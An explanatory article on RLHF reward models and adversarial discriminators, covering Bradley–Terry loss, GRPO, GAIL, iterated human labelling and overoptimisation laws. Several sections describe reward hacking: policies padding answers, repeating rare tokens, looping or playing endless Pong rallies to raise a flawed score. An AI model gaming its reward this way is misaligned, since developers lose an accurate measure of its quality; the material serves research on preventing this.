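# Discriminators as reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback

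## Reward models and discriminators in the RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it where a good answer is easy to recognise but hard to specify. For example, nobody can write a program that measures how clear an explanation is, but a reader can usually pick the clearer of two. A separate reward model learns from such judgments to give outputs a numerical score. Developers then train the language model, called the policy in this role, to produce outputs that score higher.

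A discriminator is a classifier that learns to tell two sets of outputs apart. The term comes from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another learns to distinguish them from real data. The standard RLHF reward model is also a discriminator, as its loss function shows, although reward models and discriminators have separate histories. Systems differ in which two sets of outputs the reward model separates and in whether it keeps learning while the policy trains.

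### The three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, and most later work builds on that method. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet, and hired about 40 contractors to write example responses to instructions.

The contractors first wrote example answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts trained GPT-3 to reproduce these answers token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To provide training data for the reward model, contractors then ranked four to nine responses, from best to worst, for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so this was an efficient way to collect comparisons. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the SFT model wrote responses to 31,000 further prompts that had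 no human labels. The reward model scored each response, and an algorithm adjusted the SFT model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal et al., 2024) contrasts two ways of closing the gap between predicting text and serving a user. SFT copies behaviour that people approve of, without specifying what makes it good. RLHF tries to infer the objective behind people's judgments and then optimises the policy for it. RLHF therefore assumes that a numerical function can express what the user wants and that a neural network can approximate this function. Much of the trouble with reward models comes from the second assumption, because optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs where the approximation is poor.

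### A language model that outputs one number

A language model computes a hidden state, a long vector of numbers, at each token. Its final layer, the unembedding layer, converts that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To build a reward model, OpenAI removed this layer from the SFT model and had the network output a single scalar instead. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the form that open-source tools now share, in which a small linear layer, the scalar head, takes the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and response and returns the reward. The last token is used because these models process text from left to right, so only the final position has access to the whole prompt and response.

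Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, calls this design a discriminative reward model. When Zang masked progressively more of each test sequence from the front, the model's accuracy held steady at first and fell sharply only once the mask covered more than 80% of the text. Zang takes this as a sign that the model relies too heavily on the end of the sequence. Part of the effect may be harmless, since both responses in a pair share the same prompt and masking it removes nothing that distinguishes them.

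A reward model can also be much smaller than the policy it trains. OpenAI used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, even for a 175-billion-parameter policy, because this saved computation and because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

Human labels arrive as comparisons, while the reward model must produce a score for one response at a time. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that also underlies sports and chess ratings, connects the two. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B as

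P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the labeller's actual choice:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(dispreferred)).

If the reward model scores the preferred response 1.2 and the other 0.4, the difference is 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is about 0.69, the model implies a 69% chance that a labeller would choose as this one did, and the loss is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37. Had the labeller chosen the other response, the loss would have been −ln 0.31, or about 1.17. Each training step pushes the preferred score up and the other down in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, here 0.31, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence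 barely change it.

A reward model accuracy of 69% is close to the 72.6% rate at which the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another. Because they disagreed this often, no reward model could predict their individual choices with near certainty.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss, 0.37, as scores of 1.2 and 0.4, so a reward of 1.2 has no meaning on its own. Adding a constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt because the two responses in a pair normally answer the same prompt. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI set the overall level by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

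### The reward model as a classifier

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes reward model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is the standard method for sorting items into two classes. In each pair of responses, the model learns to score the preferred one (the positive) high and the dispreferred one (the negative) low. The reward model is therefore a discriminator whose two classes come from human preferences.

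Reward models can also be trained without pairs. A binary cross-entropy loss classifies each response on its own, with a loss of −log σ(r) for a positive and −log(1 − σ(r)) for a negative. For the same two scores, the loss is 0.26 for the positive at 1.2 and 0.91 for the negative at 0.4. The negative scores below the positive, which was enough to mostly satisfy Bradley–Terry, but it accounts for most of the cross-entropy loss because its score is above zero. Since σ(0.4) ≈ 0.60, the model predicts that the response is probably a positive. Cross-entropy therefore gives the scores a fixed zero point. It also works with data that never came in pairs. Lambert's example is outcome reward models, which learn from solutions to mathematics problems labelled "correct" or "incorrect".

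Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) defend the simpler loss on theoretical grounds in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. They argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, so any order-preserving transformation of the true reward is enough, and an ordinary classifier's raw score can serve as the reward. This argument holds when a system samples many responses and keeps the best. It is weaker when an algorithm trains on the sizes of the scores, as the arithmetic of GRPO shows below.

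### Quality labels and source labels

Neither loss depends on how the positives and negatives got their labels. The InstructGPT recipe uses quality labels, which come from a person reading both responses and deciding which is better. A developer can instead use source labels, which mark expert text as positive and the policy's own text as negative. A source label records only who produced the response.

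Ye and colleagues (2025) train a discriminator of this kind in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Its positive examples are responses from GPT-5-Chat, a strong proprietary model, and its negative examples are responses from the smaller model learning to imitate it. The discriminator has the same scalar head as an ordinary reward model and uses the same Bradley–Terry loss.

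Source labels, which record whether the expert or the policy wrote a response, are cheap because they need no annotators, and a developer can produce new ones whenever the policy generates a response. They also avoid the disagreement that affects human preferences, because the source of each response is known. However, they contain no direct information about quality. If the expert makes an arithmetic slip and the policy gets the sum right, the expert's answer is still the positive example. If the expert favours long paragraphs or a stock opening phrase, those habits separate the two sets as well as sound reasoning does, and a classifier will use whatever separates them most easily.

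As the policy improves, a reward model trained on quality labels can still score one excellent response above another, and the policy's responses above the expert's. With source labels, the ideal score increases with the density ratio, which is the response's probability under the expert divided by its probability under the policy. This ratio evens out as the policy comes to match the expert, until the discriminator can do no better than chance at telling their responses apart. A source-labelled discriminator therefore moves the reinforcement learning stage back towards imitation, and its scores are only as good a guide as the expert's responses.

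### Training the policy: the KL penalty and GRPO

If the policy simply maximised the reward model's score, it could drift into text unlike anything the reward model had met in training. RLHF therefore charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model. The objective to maximise is

average of [ r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ],

where x is a prompt, y is a response that the policy wrote, π(y|x) is the probability of that response under the policy, and π_ref(y|x) its probability under the reference model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the KL penalty its name. The weight β sets its strength.

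Suppose the policy gives a response 20 times the probability that the reference model gave it. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so with β at 0.04 the penalty is 0.12, which reduces a score of 1.2 to 1.08. Small shifts add up over long responses. If each of 500 tokens becomes 5% more probable, the penalty reaches 0.98 and cancels most of the 1.2. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty in 2026, while many other regularisation methods had fallen out of use.

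There remains the matter of turning scores into updates. OpenAI used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which normally trains an additional network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average score as the expectation. Each response then gets an advantage:

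advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If four responses to one prompt score 1.2, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.6, the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is about 0.64, so their advantages are 1.41, 0.16, −0.16 and −1.41. GRPO makes every token of the first response more probable and every token of the last less probable, and barely changes the probabilities of tokens in the middle two. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far in one update. The experiments in *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses and put the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

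GRPO suits a Bradley–Terry reward model well because subtracting the group mean removes the arbitrary constant in the scores. However, dividing by the standard deviation lets a discriminator that barely separates the responses influence the policy as strongly as one that separates them clearly. Scores of 0.312, 0.304, 0.302 and 0.294 produce exactly the same four advantages as before, although the responses are now almost tied and the differences may be noise.

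The spacing of the scores also matters, which is a problem for Sun and colleagues' argument. Two discriminators can agree on every ranking and still train different policies. For example, replacing each of the original four scores with its exponential preserves their order but changes the values to 3.32, 1.49, 1.22 and 0.55, with a mean of 1.65. The second response was slightly above average and is now below average, so GRPO would discourage it instead of encouraging it.

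### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Reward hacking occurs when the policy exploits flaws in the reward to score higher without doing the task better. Lambert gives the example of a policy that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model's training makes them score well, even though no reader would prefer the result.

Overoptimisation begins when further training keeps raising the learned reward but lowers true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats it as an extreme form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. For example, a reward model may correctly learn that fuller answers tend to be better. At first the policy adds missing detail, which raises both the score and readers' satisfaction. Once it has no useful detail left to add, it starts to pad, and the score keeps rising while readers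 like the answers less. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured curves with this shape.

In overoptimisation, the policy earns high rewards even on new prompts, and the fault lies in what the reward measures. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. The KL penalty slows overoptimisation by limiting how far the policy can move from the reference model, but it does not correct the reward model, which still scores padded answers just as highly. Changing those scores requires retraining the reward model on the padded answers.

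### Two choices that separate the cases

Discriminator rewards for language models differ most in where their positive and negative examples come from and in whether the discriminator stays frozen during reinforcement learning. These two choices are independent, and researchers have tried all four combinations.

| | Frozen discriminator | Discriminator retrained as the policy changes |
|---|---|---|
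| Quality labels | InstructGPT's reward model, within each run | The iterative variant of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, with correctness of the answer as the label |
| Source labels | A comparison run by Ye and colleagues, with negatives from the SFT model | The main method of Ye and colleagues, with negatives from the current policy |

The positives determine what the policy moves towards, and the choice of negatives matters as much. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward from a source-labelled discriminator depends explicitly on which of the policy's outputs supply the negatives. A discriminator trained on early outputs learns to penalise early mistakes. If the policy has since replaced these with new mistakes, the score may not reflect the new ones at all.

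Online retraining can correct flaws in the discriminator because it keeps learning from the policy's recent outputs. When the policy exploits a flaw, examples of the exploit are added to the negatives, and the next update can lower their score. Source labels for these examples require only computation, whereas new quality labels require a person or a rule that can check the answer. However, online retraining also changes the reward during training. A frozen discriminator gives the same response the same score throughout training, so a rising reward at least means that the policy is improving by a fixed measure. With online retraining, the average reward can fall while the policy improves, because the discriminator has improved faster.

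## Generative adversarial imitation learning and what a discriminator rewards

Researchers trained models against a continually updated discriminator, first on images and then on simulated robots, well before anyone tried it on language models. They worked out mathematically that such a discriminator rewards each kind of output according to how far the policy's frequency for it falls short of the experts'. The reward can therefore favour an output that experts use less than the alternative, if the policy uses it even less than they do. A policy trained on that reward for too long between discriminator updates will overshoot the experts' frequency.

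### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained two networks together. The generator, G, turned random numbers into images. The discriminator, D, estimated the probability that an image came from the training data rather than from the generator. Both networks worked on the same quantity, which the discriminator raised and the generator lowered:

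average over real images of log D(x) + average over generated images of log(1 − D(x)).

Apart from its sign, this is the binary cross-entropy loss, so the discriminator is an ordinary classifier trained on source labels. In each round of training, the discriminator takes k gradient steps on fresh batches of real and generated images, and then the generator takes one. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which requires the least computation. Their generator scored better than the three earlier models they compared it with on handwritten digits, and came second to one of them on faces. They warned that the scoring method was noisy.

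Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that the generator's distribution converges to that of the data if the networks are flexible enough to represent any distribution, the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round, and the generator changes in small steps. Real networks only approximate these conditions. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that training can then cycle, or collapse onto a few kinds of output. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned of such a collapse if the generator trains for too long without a discriminator update.

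### From images to actions

In a generative adversarial network, gradients flow through the discriminator into the generator and indicate how each pixel should change. This does not work directly when the generator's output is a sampled word, or an action in a simulator whose inner workings are unknown. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) instead used the discriminator's score as a reward and increased it with reinforcement learning. Later methods that use discriminators as reward models for language models have the same basic structure as their method, GAIL.

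A GAIL policy learns from recordings of an expert, each a sequence of states and actions. It cannot ask the expert for more, and the task itself gives it no reward. The simplest way to use such recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each state, much as SFT trains a model to predict the next token. Small errors then lead a cloned policy into states that the recordings never covered, where it makes larger errors. GAIL instead lets the policy act for itself and compares the results with the recordings. Each round has three steps:

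1. Run the current policy in the simulator and record its states and actions.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, with the expert's state–action pairs as one class and the policy's as the other.
3. Use the discriminator's score as the reward for one policy update.

Ho and Ermon updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation, which limits the KL divergence between the old policy and the new one. This keeps each step small, as the convergence proof requires.

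Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid figure run. The experts were policies they had trained on the true reward. With four expert recordings of HalfCheetah, a running robot, GAIL scored 4,516, against 4,463 for the expert and −494 for behavioural cloning. On the humanoid, with 80 recordings, GAIL scored 10,201, against 9,575 for the expert and 1,397 for cloning. Reacher, in which an arm moves to a target, was the exception. With four recordings, cloning scored −11 and GAIL scored −67, below the −43 of a random policy. GAIL also needed a lot of training data from the simulator, including 75 million state–action pairs for the humanoid alone.

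In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) asked why adversarial methods beat cloning by so much. Cloning minimises a forward KL divergence, which penalises a policy for missing anything the expert does. The adversarial methods used other divergences, so the researchers built one that also minimised the forward KL, and it still beat cloning by a wide margin on all four robots they tested. They concluded that the advantage comes from matching the states the policy itself reaches, which cloning does not take into account.

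These results came from experts that were trained policies. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents and found that the best design choices were different when the recordings came from people instead. They also tested Ho and Ermon's suggestion of starting from a cloned policy to reduce the practice needed. The overall gain was very small. The policy usually deteriorated quickly at first because the discriminator and the network that estimated future reward were still untrained. Pretraining the policy can therefore bring little benefit if the discriminator has not been trained too.

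### The optimal discriminator

A small example shows what the discriminator's score measures. Suppose responses to a prompt come in two styles. Experts write style A 60% of the time and style B 40%, while the policy writes A 90% of the time and B 10%. A discriminator trains on equal numbers of expert and policy responses, with only the style as input. The calculations below assume that it reaches the best possible estimate each time it trains.

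Among 100 expert responses and 100 policy responses, 150 are in style A, and 60 of these come from experts. The best estimate of the probability that an A came from an expert is therefore 60/150, or 0.4. For B it is 40/50, or 0.8. In general, if experts produce a response y with probability p(y) and the policy produces it with probability q(y), the optimal discriminator is

D(y) = p(y) / (p(y) + q(y)).

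Goodfellow and colleagues derive the optimal discriminator with one line of calculus. The response y contributes p log D + q log(1 − D) to the discriminator's objective. The derivative of this expression with respect to D, p/D − q/(1 − D), is zero exactly when D = p/(p + q).

A classifier normally computes a raw score, the logit, and passes it through a sigmoid to get a probability. Inverting the sigmoid recovers the logit:

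log( D / (1 − D) ) = log( p(y) / q(y) ).

The logit is therefore the logarithm of the density ratio. In the example it is log(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 for A and log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 for B. As Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, show, unequal numbers of expert and policy responses only add a constant to every logit. (The pairwise Bradley–Terry loss leads to a related result.)

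The reward is higher for B, although experts prefer A. The policy writes B only a quarter as often as experts do, so a B is good evidence that an expert wrote the response. The reward moves the policy in the right direction, towards B, but nothing in it limits B to the experts' rate of 40%.

### Optimising a frozen reward

Suppose now that the developer freezes this discriminator and trains the policy on its logit, with a KL penalty of weight β and the original 90/10 policy as the reference model. At the optimum, the reward minus the penalty, r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), must be equal for A and B. If it were higher for one style, shifting probability to that style would improve the objective. Solving for the ratio of A to B gives

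A : B = 9 × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β) = 9 × (1/6)^(1/β).

The 9 is the reference model's ratio of A to B, and the 1/6 comes from the rewards, since log(0.6/0.9) − log(0.4/0.1) = −log 6.

With β = 1, the ratio is 9/6, or 1.5, the same as 60/40. The −log π_ref(y) in the reward cancels the +log π_ref(y) in the penalty, leaving log p(y) − log π(y), whose average is highest when the policy matches the experts.

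With β = 0.1 the ratio is 9/6¹⁰, or one A for every 6.7 million Bs. The penalty is ten times too weak to cancel the reference model's term, so the policy writes almost nothing but B. Its average reward rises from −0.23 to 1.39, while its KL divergence from the experts grows from 0.23 to 0.92. This is overoptimisation, even though the discriminator was perfectly accurate about the policy it was trained on. The β of 0.04 in the earlier KL example would make the overshoot even larger.

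### Retraining the discriminator

Retraining the discriminator often enough removes the incentive to overshoot. Once the policy writes B more than 40% of the time, an updated discriminator gives B a negative reward and A a positive one.

If the policy takes only a small step before each discriminator update, it comes to rest where the current reward and the KL penalty balance. The reward is now log(p/π), with the current policy in the denominator, so the balance requires

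(1 + β) × log(A : B) = log 1.5 + β × log 9.

With β = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.405 + 0.220 = 0.625. Dividing by 1.1 gives log(A : B) = 0.568, so the ratio of A to B is e^0.568, or about 1.77, a split of 64/36. The policy stops short of 60/40 because the penalty still pulls it towards the reference model. If each round's update changes log(A : B) by a fifth of the difference between the two styles' net rewards, A's share falls from 90% to 86% after one round, 67% after ten and 64% after twenty.

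If the developer instead fully optimises the policy between discriminator updates, the policy swings between almost all B and almost all A. With β = 0.1, the first round ends at almost all B, as before. Experts write A far more often than this policy does, so the new discriminator gives A a reward of about 15.2 and B a reward of −0.92. Optimising against these rewards produces almost all A. The next discriminator then gives B an even larger reward, and the policy returns to almost all B.

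| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen discriminator, policy fully optimised | 60/40 | Almost all B |
| Discriminator retrained after each small policy step | 79/21 | 64/36 |
| Discriminator retrained only after full optimisation | Alternates between 60/40 and 90/10 | Alternates between almost all B and almost all A |

A penalty weight that works with a frozen discriminator can thus be a poor choice when the discriminator is retrained online. With β = 1, the frozen discriminator's reward moves the policy exactly to 60/40. An updated discriminator then cannot distinguish the policy from the experts, so the reward vanishes and the penalty pulls the policy back to 90/10.

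Arenz and Neumann avoid this by penalizing the policy for moving away from its previous version instead of from a fixed reference model. When the penalty has a weight of exactly 1, the cancellation happens in every round. In the example, the policy reaches 60/40 in the first round and stays there. They prove that, with an optimal discriminator, a policy update of any size that improves this objective also brings the policy closer to the experts.

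Real discriminators are inexact, and training them to the optimum in each round takes a lot of compute and can overfit, so the balance between discriminator and policy training needs tuning. In the robot tasks of Orsini and colleagues, the best learning rate for the discriminator was sometimes 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's.

### Three ways to turn the score into a reward

The logit is only one of the rewards that researchers have used. Ho and Ermon's reward was −log(1 − D), once their labels are reversed so that D means the probability of an expert source. Goodfellow and colleagues recommended log D for training the generator. All three forms rank B above A in the example:

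| Reward | Style A (D = 0.4) | Style B (D = 0.8) | Any response once the policy matches (D = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| log D | −0.92 | −0.22 | −0.69 |
| −log(1 − D) | 0.51 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Logit, log D − log(1 − D) | −0.41 | 1.39 | 0 |

The rewards −log(1 − D) and log D differ most when the policy is still poor. Suppose the discriminator gives one response a 0.1% chance of coming from an expert and another a 1% chance. The second is clearly better, but −log(1 − D) separates them by only 0.009, while log D separates them by 2.3. Goodfellow and colleagues preferred log D because it gives the generator a much stronger signal early in training. GRPO lessens the problem by rescaling the rewards within each group.

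Each form also corresponds to a different measure of distance from the experts. The average logit over the policy's own responses is minus the KL divergence from the policy to the experts, so raising it reduces that divergence. Ho and Ermon's reward corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure built from KL divergences. Both rewards have the same optimum if the policy can match the experts exactly. Otherwise, minimising the KL divergence in this direction tends to produce a policy that reproduces some of the experts' habits well and drops others.

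In control tasks, the sign of the reward also matters, because the policy collects a reward at every step and can influence how long an episode lasts. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with an expert who goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. A looping policy returns to the first state once before it finishes. With −log(1 − D) as the reward and an optimal discriminator, the step from the first state to the second earns 0.69, the step to the goal earns 1.10, and the step back, which the expert never takes, earns 0. If each later reward counts 1% less than the one before, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the loop earns 2.44. The loop earns more because it repeats a rewarded step, and the step back isn't penalized since this reward is never negative.

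Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5 on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Every step earned the same positive reward, so the policy learned to stay upright and reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations. A good result with this reward is therefore weak evidence that the discriminator has learned anything.

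The reward log D has the opposite bias. Because it is always negative, it encourages the policy to end the episode early. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, tested log D in small grid worlds. In one, opening any of four doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. In worlds like this, where an episode could end without success, policies trained on log D settled on poor solutions.

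Jena and colleagues recommend the logit because it can be positive or negative, so it can penalise both loops and early exits. They assume a discriminator that gives every expert action the same positive reward and every other action the same negative one. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the logit is mostly negative early in training, because an untrained policy is easy to tell from an expert. During that period, it has the same bias as log D. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, attribute the logit's poor results on a set of simple video games to this effect. A bounded reward did better on the same games.

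Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this bias by having the discriminator also score the state after an episode ends, whose reward earlier methods had implicitly set to zero. When Orsini and colleagues added this correction, −log(1 − D) lost its large advantage on tasks with variable episode lengths, which suggests that much of the advantage had come from the bias.

A language model that receives one score per finished response largely avoids this problem, because GRPO subtracts any constant that all the responses share. The problem would return if the developer scored every token and added up the scores. Once the policy matched the experts, −log(1 − D) would be about 0.69 per token, so a 200-token response would score 139 and an equally expert-like 100-token response only 69.

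### Why the signal fades

As the policy approaches the experts, the density ratio approaches 1 for every response and its logarithm approaches 0. The discriminator's AUC is a useful measure of this. It is the chance that the discriminator scores a random expert response above a random policy response, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Policy's A/B split | Reward for A | Reward for B | AUC |
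|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | −0.41 | 1.39 | 0.65 |
| 75/25 | −0.22 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 64/36 | −0.06 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| 60/40 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Once the two distributions match, even a perfect classifier gives every response the same score. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this makes GAIL's final discriminator unsuitable as a reward for later training. They write the logit as f(y) − log π(y), where the policy supplies the second term and only f is learned. In the example, f converges to log p(y), which is −0.51 for A and −0.92 for B, and it keeps these values after the policy matches the experts. Maximising f alone would make the policy produce only A, so their method also rewards the policy for varied output, which makes 60/40 the optimum.

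In practice the score never becomes perfectly flat, because the discriminator trains on finite samples and learns chance differences between them. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so even small differences in score can produce full-sized updates, some of which push the policy away from the experts.

The signal can also fade while the policy's answers are still flawed. Suppose experts make a certain arithmetic slip in 5% of their responses and the discriminator can detect it. A policy that makes the slip equally often gets no reward for avoiding it. A policy that makes it in only 1% of responses receives log(0.05/0.01) = 1.61 for each slip and log(0.95/0.99) = −0.04 for each correct answer, so training pushes it back towards the experts' error rate.

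## Iterated RLHF: retraining the reward model on fresh human comparisons

A reward model trained on people's preferences goes out of date as the policy changes. It learns from the initial policy's outputs, and Chaudhari and colleagues point out that few of those deserve a high reward, so it has little evidence for ranking the better outputs the policy produces later. In each round, iterated RLHF collects new human comparisons of the current policy's outputs, retrains the reward model on them and then trains the policy further.

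### Simulated robots and Atari games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games without showing them the true reward. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. The reward model scored each timestep, and the Bradley–Terry loss compared the two clips' total scores. Acting, labelling and reward model training ran in parallel, so new comparisons used clips from a recent version of the policy. With 700 human comparisons, the robot agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

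In one variant, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. A program supplied the labels from the true reward, 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. The agents did poorly. In Pong, for example, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward because the situations an agent meets change as it learns. An untrained Pong player loses far more points than it wins, so the early comparisons probably contained much more evidence about losing points than about winning them. The reward model could have been accurate about early play and still failed to reward a competent player for scoring.

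For the Atari games, the researchers updated the reward model during reinforcement learning, but they first trained it on some initial comparisons because an untrained one might lead the agent to learn a bad policy that it could not unlearn. They requested labels most often at the beginning and halved the rate each time the agent's total experience doubled. This gave them a reasonable reward model early on and left some labels for situations that only a better agent would reach.

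### Online labels for language models

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) compared the same two ways of collecting labels on GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. Labellers chose the best of four outputs. In the offline version, they saw only the original model's outputs. In the online version, they kept judging the current policy's outputs, and the system retrained the reward model 19 times during reinforcement learning. Each retraining started from the original language model and used every label collected so far.

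| Task | Labels | Online policy preferred | Offline policy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story in a positive tone | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Continuing a story with vivid description | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| Summarising news articles | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Online labels made no clear difference to style, perhaps because the style tasks needed so little data, but they seemed to help with summaries. (For Reddit posts, the paper's introduction gives 71%, but its results give 64%.) But the summary results are noisy. On Reddit posts, the policy trained with 60,000 online labels lost 40–60 to one trained with 30,000, which suggests that chance differences between training runs can be almost as large as the apparent benefit of online labels.

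More labels also did not correct a bias in the labels. The online summarisation policies copied 71% of their sentences whole from the source for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that labellers were using copying as a quick test of accuracy. They had not told labellers to penalise copying, and the online setup made quality control harder, so they did not notice the problem in time. A reward model retrained on such labels will learn to reward copying more consistently.

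Online collection also tied labelling, reward model training and reinforcement learning into one system, so a bug in any part stopped all three. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that working in batches would be better: collect labels, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, and then collect labels on the new policy.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic followed this pattern, with new rounds roughly every week. Crowdworkers talked to the latest policies and compared two responses at each turn. The researchers added these comparisons to the earlier ones, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's outputs less varied, so the researchers deployed several versions at once to keep the comparisons diverse.

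The researchers had already seen a fixed reward model become unreliable. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and used one of the models to train a policy. The two models' scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training scored the policy higher than the other did. This test may miss some overoptimisation, since both models can make the same mistakes.

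The policies trained in weekly rounds were better, but they had also benefited from about 20% more data and improved training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained two policies, each with a different reward model. The first reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of early models' outputs. The second learned from the same number, divided equally between early models, models whose outputs had been filtered by a reward model, and policies from the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second reward model. Comparisons of better outputs were therefore more useful than the same number of comparisons of early ones, although the experiment does not separate the effect of the filtered outputs from that of the weekly policies' outputs.

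New comparisons help only if they show what a better output looks like. To collect harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the *more* harmful of each pair to continue the conversation. The data therefore contained many bad responses and few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Some early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response in future.

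### Measuring overoptimisation against a fixed reward model

Measuring a policy's true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), researchers at OpenAI instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model, as true quality. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

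They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The researchers measured how far each method moved from the initial policy by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

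The initial policy scores zero. The coefficient α reflects how efficiently optimisation improves true quality at first, and β reflects how quickly that improvement declines. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the curve is easy to calculate. The coefficients here, α = 1 and β = 0.2, are only illustrative:

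| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. Choosing the best of 60,000 responses gives a slightly lower gold score than choosing the best of 100, because a larger sample contains more responses that the proxy overrates.

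The amount of data mattered as well as the size of the model. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size predicted preferences little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold score a policy reached at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

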